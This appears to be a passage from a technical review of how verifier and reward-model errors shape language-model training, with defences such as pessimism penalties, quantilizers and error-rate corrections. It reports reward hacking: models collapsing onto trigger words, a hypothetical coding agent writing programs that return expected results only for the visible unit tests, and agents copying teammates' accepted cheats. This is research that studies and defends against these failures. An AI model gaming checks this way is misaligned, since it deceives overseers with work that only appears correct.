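But many verifiers always give the same answer the same verdict. If training with such a verifier only made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, it would end with the accepted answers in their original proportions, so accuracy would have the same ceiling as with best-of-N. In the earlier example of a policy in training, the deterministic verifier had error rates of 10% and a ceiling of 90%, and the policy reached 89% accuracy after the stronger of the two boosts.

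Even fixed errors can average out if they follow no pattern that the policy can learn. When the policy trains on new problems at every step, a wrong answer that happened to pass on an old problem doesn't help it on later ones.

### Equal J, unequal results

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems, sampled eight programs per problem, flipped the verdicts at random, and ran each setting five times. The table gives the share of 594 new problems that the model solved on its first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

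| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted whether accuracy rose or fell, but the two settings with a J of 0.3 gave different gains. Accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points with only false negatives and by 1.8 with only false positives, a difference of about eight problems out of 594. The experiment does not show that noisy rewards eventually lead to full accuracy, because training stopped after two passes through the problems, when even the model trained with a perfect verifier had reached only 20.8%.

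Rad and colleagues relate the gap to how fast errors disappear late in training. In their theory, however, wrong answers disappear faster at that stage when there are no false negatives, which would favour the verifier with only false positives. The factor 1/σ, which comes from dividing rewards by their standard deviation, explains the gap better. On a problem where 12.8% of programs are correct, the verifier with only false negatives accepts about 4% of programs, and the one with only false positives accepts about 74%. Rewards vary less in the first case, so the division magnifies each acceptance more. By this calculation, learning is about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives in very large groups, and 1.25 times as fast in groups of eight.

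The policy learns equally fast from the two verifiers when half of the programs are correct, and when more than half are correct it learns faster from the one with only false positives. So when errors are random, which kind is more harmful depends on whether the policy is mostly wrong or mostly right. This doesn't explain every result, since Tan and colleagues also found that over-reward did more damage than under-reward at the same noise level.

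### Delay, plateau and collapse

A policy can exploit an error that follows a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared such errors with random ones by training two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums exactly, so the researchers knew the true reward even after they added errors they had designed to the program's verdicts. Each run had up to 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four answers per problem.

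The table gives the models' accuracy on 500 further problems after training. Before training, Qwen got 20.6% right and OLMo 16.2%.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common format for equations | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
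| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

When errors delay learning, accuracy rises more slowly but ends near the level reached with a correct verifier. For example, when the verifier rejected a common format, the models first learned to avoid that format and then improved as usual. Random false negatives harmed OLMo more than random false positives did, which fits the calculation above, since most of OLMo's answers were correct by the end of training. For Qwen, random false positives did slightly more harm.

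If the true reward is correct arithmetic, even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, although its false negative rate started near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. A designer who also wanted readable answers in English would count these changes as lasting damage from undervaluation.

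In a plateau, accuracy improves but levels off too low. When near misses counted as correct, the false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so the models had nothing to learn from. Accuracy stayed well above its starting level because getting close to the right number takes mostly correct arithmetic. The models rewarded for "Certainly" began their answers with the word and mostly reasoned correctly after it.

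Accuracy falls in a collapse. The models rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code followed by an invented result, instead of just inserting the word into their usual answers.

The verifiers in the last three rows never reject a correct answer, so J equals 1 minus the false positive rate and cannot be negative. Accuracy still collapsed. Rad and colleagues' formula fails to predict this because it assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct.

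For example, suppose a policy writes code in 10% of its answers and always gets those wrong, while 20% of its other answers are correct. A verifier whose only error is accepting all code has a false positive rate of 12% and a J of 0.88. The best-of-N ceiling is 64%, since out of 100 answers the verifier accepts 18 correct ones and 10 containing code. Training would stop at 64% too if it only changed the probabilities of individual answers. But a policy can learn to write code more easily than to add correctly, so it comes to write code in nearly every answer, and accuracy falls towards zero.

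### Which patterns a policy learns

Egashira and colleagues looked for what determines whether training plateaus or collapses. They calculated a conditional advantage for each trigger, the pattern that makes the verifier accept an answer. To do this, they took the true reward of each answer containing the trigger, subtracted the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and averaged the results. The conditional advantage is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the policy's other answers.

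They then trained OLMo with each of 51 three-word phrases as the trigger, all found in 5% to 15% of its starting answers. Four of them show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of starting answers | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the prompt |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | To describe its additions with the phrase |
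| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase in correct working |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To answer correctly without the phrase |

A common phrase leads to collapse if it is correlated with bad answers and to a plateau if it is correlated with good ones. A rarer phrase tends to disappear if it is correlated with bad answers, but it can still spread if it is correlated with good ones, because training on correct answers also makes the phrase more common.

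A likely reason is that the trigger competes with correct arithmetic. An answer with the trigger earns 0.8 more than the average ordinary answer when 20% of ordinary answers are correct, but only 0.1 more when 90% are. A trigger that is rare at the start may therefore lose most of its advantage before it spreads.

The starting policy therefore affects the damage as much as the verifier does. The "python" error did not harm Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, because it never wrote the word during training. But accepting near misses usually made that model's accuracy collapse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them provided little signal for improvement.

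The verifier's initial error rate predicts final accuracy poorly. In one test, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, so that it accepted only those that were too high or only those that were too low. The verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range steadily pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

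A pattern also does less damage if it is hard for the policy to produce. When the verifier accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range, the false positive rate usually stayed below 30% and the error only delayed training. The models exploited this error most when the range was near 300 tokens, roughly the length of their answers when trained with a correct verifier.

Egashira and colleagues also tested triggers that worked only some of the time. When "python" worked 80% of the time, it slowed training considerably but no longer caused a complete collapse. At 50%, training was nearly normal. This fits Rad and colleagues' theory if we apply it separately to the answers that contain the trigger. A verifier that accepts all of these answers has a J of 0 among them, because it treats correct and wrong ones alike. If the trigger works 80% of the time, J among them is 0.2, and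 at 50% it is 0.5, so correct answers are again rewarded more often than wrong ones.

The two kinds of error can also interact. In one combination, the verifier rejected all English answers and accepted non-English answers containing "Certainly". Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped using "Certainly", and was only delayed, whereas OLMo collapsed completely.

The main outcomes were the same across three random seeds and in a larger model, OLMo3-32B. But all the experiments used one arithmetic task and errors that the researchers designed. The word triggers imitate AI judges' tendency to reward empty phrases. A real judge may have many such tendencies at once, and they may depend on the question as well as the answer.

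### Can a policy reach an error it has never sampled?

In Rad and colleagues' theory, an answer with zero probability at the start keeps zero probability, so the policy never produces it, even if the verifier overvalues it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that if the score is wrong only for outputs that the starting policy is very unlikely to produce, training on the score gives almost the same policy as training on the true reward. This holds even if each update accounts for every possible output, because an output's influence on the update is proportional to its probability.

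The guarantee weakens as training continues, because the largest starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially with training time. In the paper's units, when the vectors that describe the outputs have length 1, each unit of time divides that probability by about 22,000. Best-of-N can only choose among the outputs it samples, and an output with a probability of one in a million has only a 0.1% chance of appearing among 1,000 samples.

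A system that plans may not need to find an error by chance, because it can predict what an output would score before producing anything like it. For example, a coding agent that can read its unit tests could write a program that returns the expected results for exactly those inputs, even if it has never written such a program before. This is consistent with the theorems, because the agent's reasoning leads to the program, so the program's probability is not close to zero. But a developer who looked for such programs among the agent's ordinary outputs might find none and wrongly conclude that the agent could not find the error.

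Whether a planning system would do this depends on what it aims for and what it knows. Training reinforces behaviour that earned reward, but the resulting policy may not aim for the score. A system that does aim for the score must also predict the scorer's errors, which is much harder for a learned reward model than for a visible set of tests. Access to the reward model would make this easier. Kwa and colleagues searched Starling, a reward model, and found a high-scoring sequence that their chatbot would almost never write. If a system found such an output by planning and acted on it immediately, any harm would come before people could label the output and correct its score.

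Agents can also learn about an error from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. A cheat was a submission that passed an automated check without properly solving the task. When the record of teammates' work was empty and agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone.

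Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. The behaviour also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents previously exposed to an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose earlier record had been empty. Agents can therefore exploit an error far more often in a group than they would find it on their own.

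Cheating rates vary widely between current agents. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports average rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives Gray Swan's figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash as 62.8%. These rates measure agents' behaviour, not whether scorers overvalue more often than they undervalue.

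### When undervaluing speeds up learning

Undervaluing a mediocre output can help a policy find a better one. Shang and colleagues prove this for a simple policy that answers a single prompt. Each output has a logit, a number that rises as the output becomes more probable relative to the others. When the outputs share no features, training changes each logit at the rate

probability of the output × (its score − the policy's average score)

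A common output with a fairly good score can therefore grow faster than a rare output with the best score. Suppose the best output is worth 1 and has probability 1%, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and has probability 20%, and the rest are worth −1. The average is −0.62. If the scores are accurate, the best output's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, and the mediocre one's at 0.2 × 1.42, or about 0.28. As the mediocre output takes up most of the probability, the average approaches 0.8, and the best output, by now even rarer, grows extremely slowly.

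If the scorer instead gives the mediocre output −1, the average starts at −0.98. The best output's logit grows at a rate of about 0.020 while every other logit falls, so the policy moves straight to the best output.

Shang and colleagues prove that the training time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough. But ignoring constants, making the best output a million times rarer raises the guaranteed ratio of the two training times only about threefold, though the actual ratio may be larger. The result also depends on what the outputs have in common. If the mediocre output resembles the best one, learning to produce it need not delay learning to produce the best one.

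They classify errors by their effect on training:

- **Beneficial errors** include giving a low score to a mediocre output that is more common than the best one.
- **Benign errors** include wrong scores that stay below the policy's starting average, unless they concern the best output, and wrong scores on outputs that the policy almost never produces.
- **Harmful errors** include scoring a bad output above the best one, which can lead to reward hacking. Giving a common bad output a middling score is also harmful, because the policy can get stuck on it.

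Overvaluation can therefore be benign too. In the example, scoring one rare bad output at −0.7 instead of −1 makes little difference, because −0.7 is still below the average.

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on requests with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. They trained Qwen3-1.7B either with 0.5 points for each constraint it met or with 1 point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, the model learned both constraints with partial credit but not with the stricter reward.

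Whether a reward in this experiment overvalues or undervalues half-correct answers depends on what the designer wants. If meeting one constraint is worth half as much as meeting both, the stricter reward undervalues half-correct answers but can still produce a better policy. If an answer is worth something only when it meets both constraints, partial credit overvalues half-correct answers.

The classification also helps a little in comparing reward models. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and used another reward model as the true reward. The usual test of a reward model counts every pair of answers that it ranks in the wrong order. The test usually predicted which reward model would work best more accurately when it ignored mistakes in which the worse answer still scored below the policy's average. Even so, the correlation stayed below 0.4, and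 in some settings it was negative.

### When undervaluing does lasting harm

Undervaluing the best output is different, because the policy may never learn to produce it. If the scorer in the example gave the best output −1 and scored the others correctly, the policy would settle on the mediocre output and lose 0.2. If it instead scored a bad output above all the others, the policy could lose 2. The policy can lose at most the difference between the best output and the next best from an isolated undervaluation, but it can lose the difference between the best and the worst from an isolated overvaluation.

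This limit doesn't hold when the scorer undervalues all the good outputs. Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejects every answer in a whole domain, training on that domain can at best plateau. The English-only errors caused only a delay because the models could switch to another language. When every answer to a question earns 0, the model has no rewarded alternative, and best-of-N is no better than choosing at random.

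A verifier that rejects almost every correct answer has nearly the same effect as one that rejects everything. Suppose 30% of a policy's answers are correct and training compares them in groups of eight. If the verifier rejects a random 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, about 92% of groups contain at least one accepted answer. If it rejects 99% of correct answers, only about 2.4% of groups do, and the policy learns nothing from the other groups. In theory this only delays learning, but the delay could outlast any practical training run. The cause would not be clear from the rewards alone, since a policy that cannot solve the problems would also get almost no reward.

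## How should training allow for the likely direction of error?

Any correction for reward-model errors assumes something about their direction. Lowering a doubtful score helps if the reward model has overvalued the output, but increases the error if it has undervalued it. Most methods guard against overvaluation because selection favours overvalued outputs, even when errors are balanced beforehand. The harm these methods do depends on how many good outputs they mark down along with the bad ones.

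### Penalising uncertain scores

In reinforcement learning, pessimism means judging an option by a low estimate of its value instead of the most likely one. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply this idea to best-of-N. Their method, called caution, picks the answer with the highest value of

score − λ × unfamiliarity

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

To measure how unfamiliar an answer is, they use the reward model's inner layers, which turn each answer into a long list of numbers before the last layer produces a score. They train a second, smaller network to predict the list from one layer, using ordinary answers from the policy, so nobody has to label anything. The second network learns to predict the list well for typical answers and tends to do badly on unusual ones. They use its squared prediction error as the measure of unfamiliarity.

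Caution reverses an older technique called curiosity, which gives an agent a bonus for high prediction error to encourage exploration. The bonus makes sense when the agent will find out what the unfamiliar option is worth. With best-of-N, the chosen answer may go to a user without anyone correcting its score.

Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and an existing reward model trained on human preferences. They drew N answers per problem, with N up to 512. The second network was trained only on answers to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), so the other two test sets were new to it. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

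| Test set | Reward model alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On school mathematics, caution raised accuracy at 512 samples by 9.6 percentage points. The paper's figure of 15.5% is the relative gain from the reward model's result at 512 samples to caution's best result.

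Most of the gain came from choosing typical answers. Familiarity alone did nearly as well as familiarity combined with the reward model's scores on school mathematics, and better on the other two sets. Typical answers also tend to follow the requested format, so the gain may partly reflect formatting. On one problem, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer in the wrong format first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th.

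Caution roughly doubles the computation needed to score the answers. The second network must also be poor at predicting the reward model's internal numbers for unusual answers. A larger version predicted these numbers more accurately, including for unusual answers, and accuracy at 512 samples was slightly lower. When a random network's numbers replaced the reward model's, accuracy at 512 samples never exceeded 74.9%.

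An earlier form of pessimism uses an ensemble of several reward models trained separately for the same task. The developer takes the lowest of their scores, or the average minus a multiple of their spread. If three models score an answer 3, 2 and 1, the cautious score might be 1. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles help against over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues concluded the same year that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. An ensemble can reveal only errors on which its members disagree. If all three models overrate flattery by two points, the spread of their scores doesn't increase, so the flattering answer gets no extra penalty. Each added model also has to be trained and run.

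### What pessimism does to good but unfamiliar answers

Prediction error and disagreement measure how large an error might be, but not its sign. The invented example below applies a penalty with λ = 1 to three answers.

| Answer | True reward | Score | Unfamiliarity | Error before | Cautious score | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard solution | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
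| Padded nonsense | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | +2.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Original proof | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −2.0 |

Without the penalty, best-of-3 returns the nonsense. With it, best-of-3 returns the standard solution, which is an improvement. But the reward model already undervalued the original proof, and the penalty makes that error four times as large. No value of λ would make best-of-3 select the proof, because the nonsense is equally unfamiliar and has a higher score.

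Shrinkage pulls noisy scores towards the average, so it raises those that are below average, whereas a pessimistic penalty lowers every uncertain score. If developers train on cautious scores, the policy will produce fewer unfamiliar answers, and people will have fewer chances to discover that some are good.

Yu and colleagues make a similar criticism of the method in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), which keeps the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the policy's. They argue that this penalises all unusual answers alike, including better ones. Caution is more selective because it uses features that the reward model has learned, but it still cannot distinguish the proof from the nonsense if both are equally hard to predict.

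### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of limit, the quantilizer, in 2016. A quantilizer takes a base distribution that the designer trusts, such as the outputs of a policy before optimisation, and keeps only the highest-scoring fraction q. It then draws an output at random from that fraction, preserving the original relative probabilities. With 10,000 sampled answers and q = 1%, it would keep the top 100 and pick one of them at random.

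Discarding the rest makes each remaining output at most 1/q times as probable as before. For any cost c that is never negative, therefore,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ expected cost under the base distribution / q

If the base distribution produces a disastrous output one time in a million, a 1% quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000. An agent that maximised the score would produce that output every time if it scored highest.

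The bound needs no prior over the sign of the errors. Taking the cost to be the size of any overvaluation, and zero for other outputs, gives

expected true reward ≥ expected score − average overvaluation under the base distribution / q

If overvaluation averages 0.02 on the base distribution, a 5% quantilizer's expected true reward is at most 0.4 below its expected score. The same argument bounds undervaluation. The designer only needs to know that large errors are rare among ordinary outputs.

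A KL penalty gives no such guarantee, because it limits an average. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed scores, a policy with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 made scores above a million ten trillion times more likely. A 1% quantilizer could make them at most 100 times more likely. Best-of-N could make them at most N times more likely, since an output can win only if it is among the N drawn.

The bound is useless when errors are common in the base distribution. Suppose again that true reward rises steadily with score, except that the top 1% of outputs exploit a flaw and have a true reward of 0. A 10% quantilizer gets an average true reward of 0.85, slightly more than best-of-10. A 1% quantilizer gets 0, because it keeps only the outputs that exploit the flaw.

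A quantilizer also gives up some possible gain. It cannot produce an excellent output that is absent from the base distribution, and it discards any output that the scorer undervalues enough to fall below the cutoff. If the agent quantilizes each step separately, the guarantee weakens as the task gets longer. With q = 10% at each of ten steps, a sequence of actions could become up to ten billion times more likely than under the base distribution.

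### Corrections aimed at one direction

Developers who know which way a scorer errs can correct it directly. Agrawal and colleagues did this for the process reward model that accepted 69.3% of wrong steps. They trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of next steps for the same partial solution, one correct and one wrong, so that it learned to rank the two steps instead of judging each separately. Human labels supplied about 26,000 pairs. The researchers increased this to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps, since a step that is right at the end of a solution is out of place near the beginning.

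Training on 12,000 pairs lowered the share of wrong steps accepted to 61.1%, and presenting them in order of difficulty lowered it to 60.6%. Adding later steps as wrong examples, but judging each step separately, lowered it only to 67.0%. The full method, which combined all three changes, lowered it to 47.1%.

The new model rejected more correct steps than the old one, but it had a better trade-off between the two errors across a range of thresholds, so training had done more than raise its threshold. Treating later steps as wrong in the training data might still teach the model to mark down solutions that validly skip ahead. Another possible problem is that the researchers discarded pairs in which the model scored the wrong step higher. These pairs were too hard to learn from, but they are the clearest cases of overvaluation.

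Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, correct overvaluation while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent outputs with their scores. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage and writes a description of at most one new habit. A smaller model then checks every output against the current list, and the training reward becomes

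score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the output

The system drops a habit from the list when the policy stops showing it.

In tests on counselling conversations and short stories, training on the reward model alone kept raising that model's scores, but results on separate quality benchmarks peaked and then fell.

| Task | Training reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score after 200 steps |
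|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Short stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies ended up starting with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The language model that wrote the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method. But the final gap was similar with a different grader, Kimi-K3 (4.06 against 3.54).

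The researchers also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons that favoured answers without the listed habits. They then trained a new policy, which exploited the new reward model too, mostly through different habits. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons had hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so the exploitation could not have been predicted from it.

Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result for an AI judge that accepted certain meaningless tokens. Training the judge to reject them prevented all eight collapses that the original judge caused. But a new search still found tokens that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

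Evolving penalties also have drawbacks. A model must check every training output, and a habit has to appear in several outputs before the system can penalise it. The method also concentrates on outputs with above-average scores, because the reward model already discourages the rest. It is therefore unlikely to find good outputs that the reward model undervalues.

Answer checkers mostly reject too much, so the natural correction is to restore rewards they wrongly withheld. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to re-examine only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. If TinyV judges a rejected answer correct, that answer earns full reward. Answers that the checker accepted keep their reward. Using TinyV adds about 6% to training time.

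Re-examination helps most when the policy rarely succeeds. Early in training, the rule-based checker found no correct answer in the group for 50% of problems, while AI annotators found none for only 35%. GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group gets the same reward, so the policy missed problems it could have learned from.

With TinyV, average accuracy across four test sets rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. For the first model, nearly all of the gain came from a test set that the researchers built from answers that are hard to verify. The average gain on the other three was only 0.2 points, but those sets were marked by the rule-based checker, which may have missed correct answers in unusual forms. The training problems were also ones where the checker had rejected correct answers, so the benefit on ordinary problems could be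 smaller.

A second verifier that rechecks only rejections can never reduce false positives, and it adds one whenever it accepts a wrong answer. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, and a second verifier then accepts 80% of the wrongly rejected answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Together they reject 2% of correct answers and accept 5% of wrong ones, so Youden's index J rises from 0.90 to 0.93. But if 30% of the policy's answers are correct, the ceiling on best-of-N accuracy falls from 100% to 89%. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's own false positive rate is unreported.

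### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows both error rates, simple algebra can remove their average effect. As before, α is the false positive rate and γ the false negative rate. A correct output earns 1 − γ on average and a wrong one earns α. The corrected reward is

(r̂ − α) / J, where J = 1 − α − γ

and it averages 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, an accepted output earns 1.14 and a rejected one earns −0.29. The correction favours neither sign, since it uses whatever rates the developer supplies.

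As J approaches zero, the corrected rewards become large and erratic. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.4, they are +5 and −5, and the policy needs many samples for the errors to average out. GRPO normalises rewards within each group, which would undo this rescaling, so the published methods apply their corrections after that step.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimated error rates for real reward models and used them to correct training. Gupta and Joshi report a gain in mathematics of up to 6.7 points. They also describe a correction that needs only the false negative rate, which a developer can estimate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small verifier. When the checker rejected answers because of their format, the score was 31.2 with this correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, correction added 1.2 to 2.8 points.

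These methods assume that every correct answer has the same chance of rejection and every wrong answer the same chance of acceptance. Errors in the answer key break that assumption. Suppose the key is wrong for one problem in ten and lists the policy's most common mistake as the correct answer. On those problems, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts the mistake, so J is negative there, even though its average across all problems is high. Dividing by the average J makes all the rewards a little larger and still trains the policy to make the mistake. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a correction failed on labels of this kind even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the labels helped.

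No published study has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested any defence against such errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. In the arithmetic experiments with trigger words, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed when a perfect verifier supplied the verdicts at every tenth step. Preventing collapse required correct verdicts at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

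### Fewer false positives or a higher J?

Researchers disagree about what a good verifier should maximise. Agrawal and colleagues prioritise precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Rad and colleagues favour J, because its sign determines whether their simulated policy learns and its size determines how fast.

The two goals can favour different verifiers. Suppose a strict verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers and rejects 60% of correct ones, while a lenient verifier accepts 15% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones. J is 0.39 for the strict verifier and 0.80 for the lenient one. The table gives the accuracy of best-of-N with each verifier when 30% of the policy's answers are correct. As before, the choice is random if the verifier rejects every answer.

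| Answers compared | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 52% | 63% |
| 16 | 86% | 73% |
| 64 | 94% | 73% |

The lenient verifier is better with 4 answers because the strict one often rejects all of them. With 16 or more, the strict verifier nearly always accepts something, and what it accepts is usually correct. A developer who compared them on 4 answers would choose the wrong one for 64 answers. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves more broadly that accuracy depends on the shape of the curve relating a verifier's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, and that accuracy with a lot of computation generally cannot be predicted from accuracy with a little.

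When errors are random, training favours the lenient verifier. By Rad and colleagues' formula, the policy would at first learn about 1.4 times as fast with it as with the strict one. Their theory also implies that both verifiers eventually lead to full accuracy, but *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* casts doubt on that. When two small models were trained on school mathematics with added errors, using more answers per problem did not close the accuracy gap. Gupta and Joshi note that under a KL penalty, even in theory, the policy settles at a point that depends on J, so a higher J may improve the final policy as well as the speed of learning.

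Neither measure is enough when the policy can learn to trigger an error. A verifier that accepted everything containing "python" had a high J at first, but its few false positives ruined training. Removing such a trigger is worth rejecting many more correct answers, provided the verifier still accepts some correct answers to most problems.

A low false-positive rate matters most when a developer selects once from many samples, or trains against a verifier with errors that the policy can exploit. J is the better guide when errors are random and the policy trains on many new problems. Sometimes a developer can combine the verifier's verdicts with a majority vote instead of relying on them alone. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier with a precision of only 25% to 39%. Using its verdicts to give some answers more weight in the vote improved on ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 comparisons,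 while discarding the answers it rejected did harm.

### Measuring the sign of the errors

Because these methods suit different errors, a developer needs to know both error rates on the outputs that the policy produces. Neither overall accuracy nor J shows the direction of the errors. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both rates at the start and end of training, and testing the effects of false positives and false negatives separately.

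Someone has to check both accepted and rejected outputs. A simple random sample works badly late in training, when it may contain very few rejected outputs. Drawing a fixed number from each group and scaling the results up works better. In the invented example below, a developer takes 10,000 outputs at each stage and has experts check 200 accepted and 200 rejected ones.

| | Start of training | End of training |
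|---|---|---|
| Outputs accepted | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrong, out of 200 accepted outputs checked | 10 | 20 |
| Correct, out of 200 rejected outputs checked | 30 | 60 |
| Estimated false positives | 200 | 900 |
| Estimated false negatives | 900 | 300 |
| Estimated false positive rate | 4% | 56% |
| Estimated false negative rate | 19% | 4% |

Most errors at the start of training are undervaluations, so rechecking rejected answers would be a sensible correction. By the end, most are overvaluations, and rechecking rejected answers would address only the less common error. The policy has improved from 47% to 84% correct, but its average reward has risen faster, from 40% to 90%. Samples of this size leave some uncertainty, since 20 wrong outputs among 200 is compatible with a true share of about 7% to 15%.

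For a reward model without a natural zero, the equivalent is the change in mean error from the starting policy to the trained one, which Wahi suggests reporting. To measure it, the developer needs human ratings of both policies' outputs on one scale and must keep the reward model's zero and unit fixed between the two measurements.

Developers can find good answers that the policy has stopped giving by scoring saved outputs from the starting policy and answers written by people, then checking those that score low. Ordinary samples also miss flaws in the scorer that the policy has not yet found, so Gupta and Joshi recommend testing any model-based verifier by deliberately searching for outputs that fool it.
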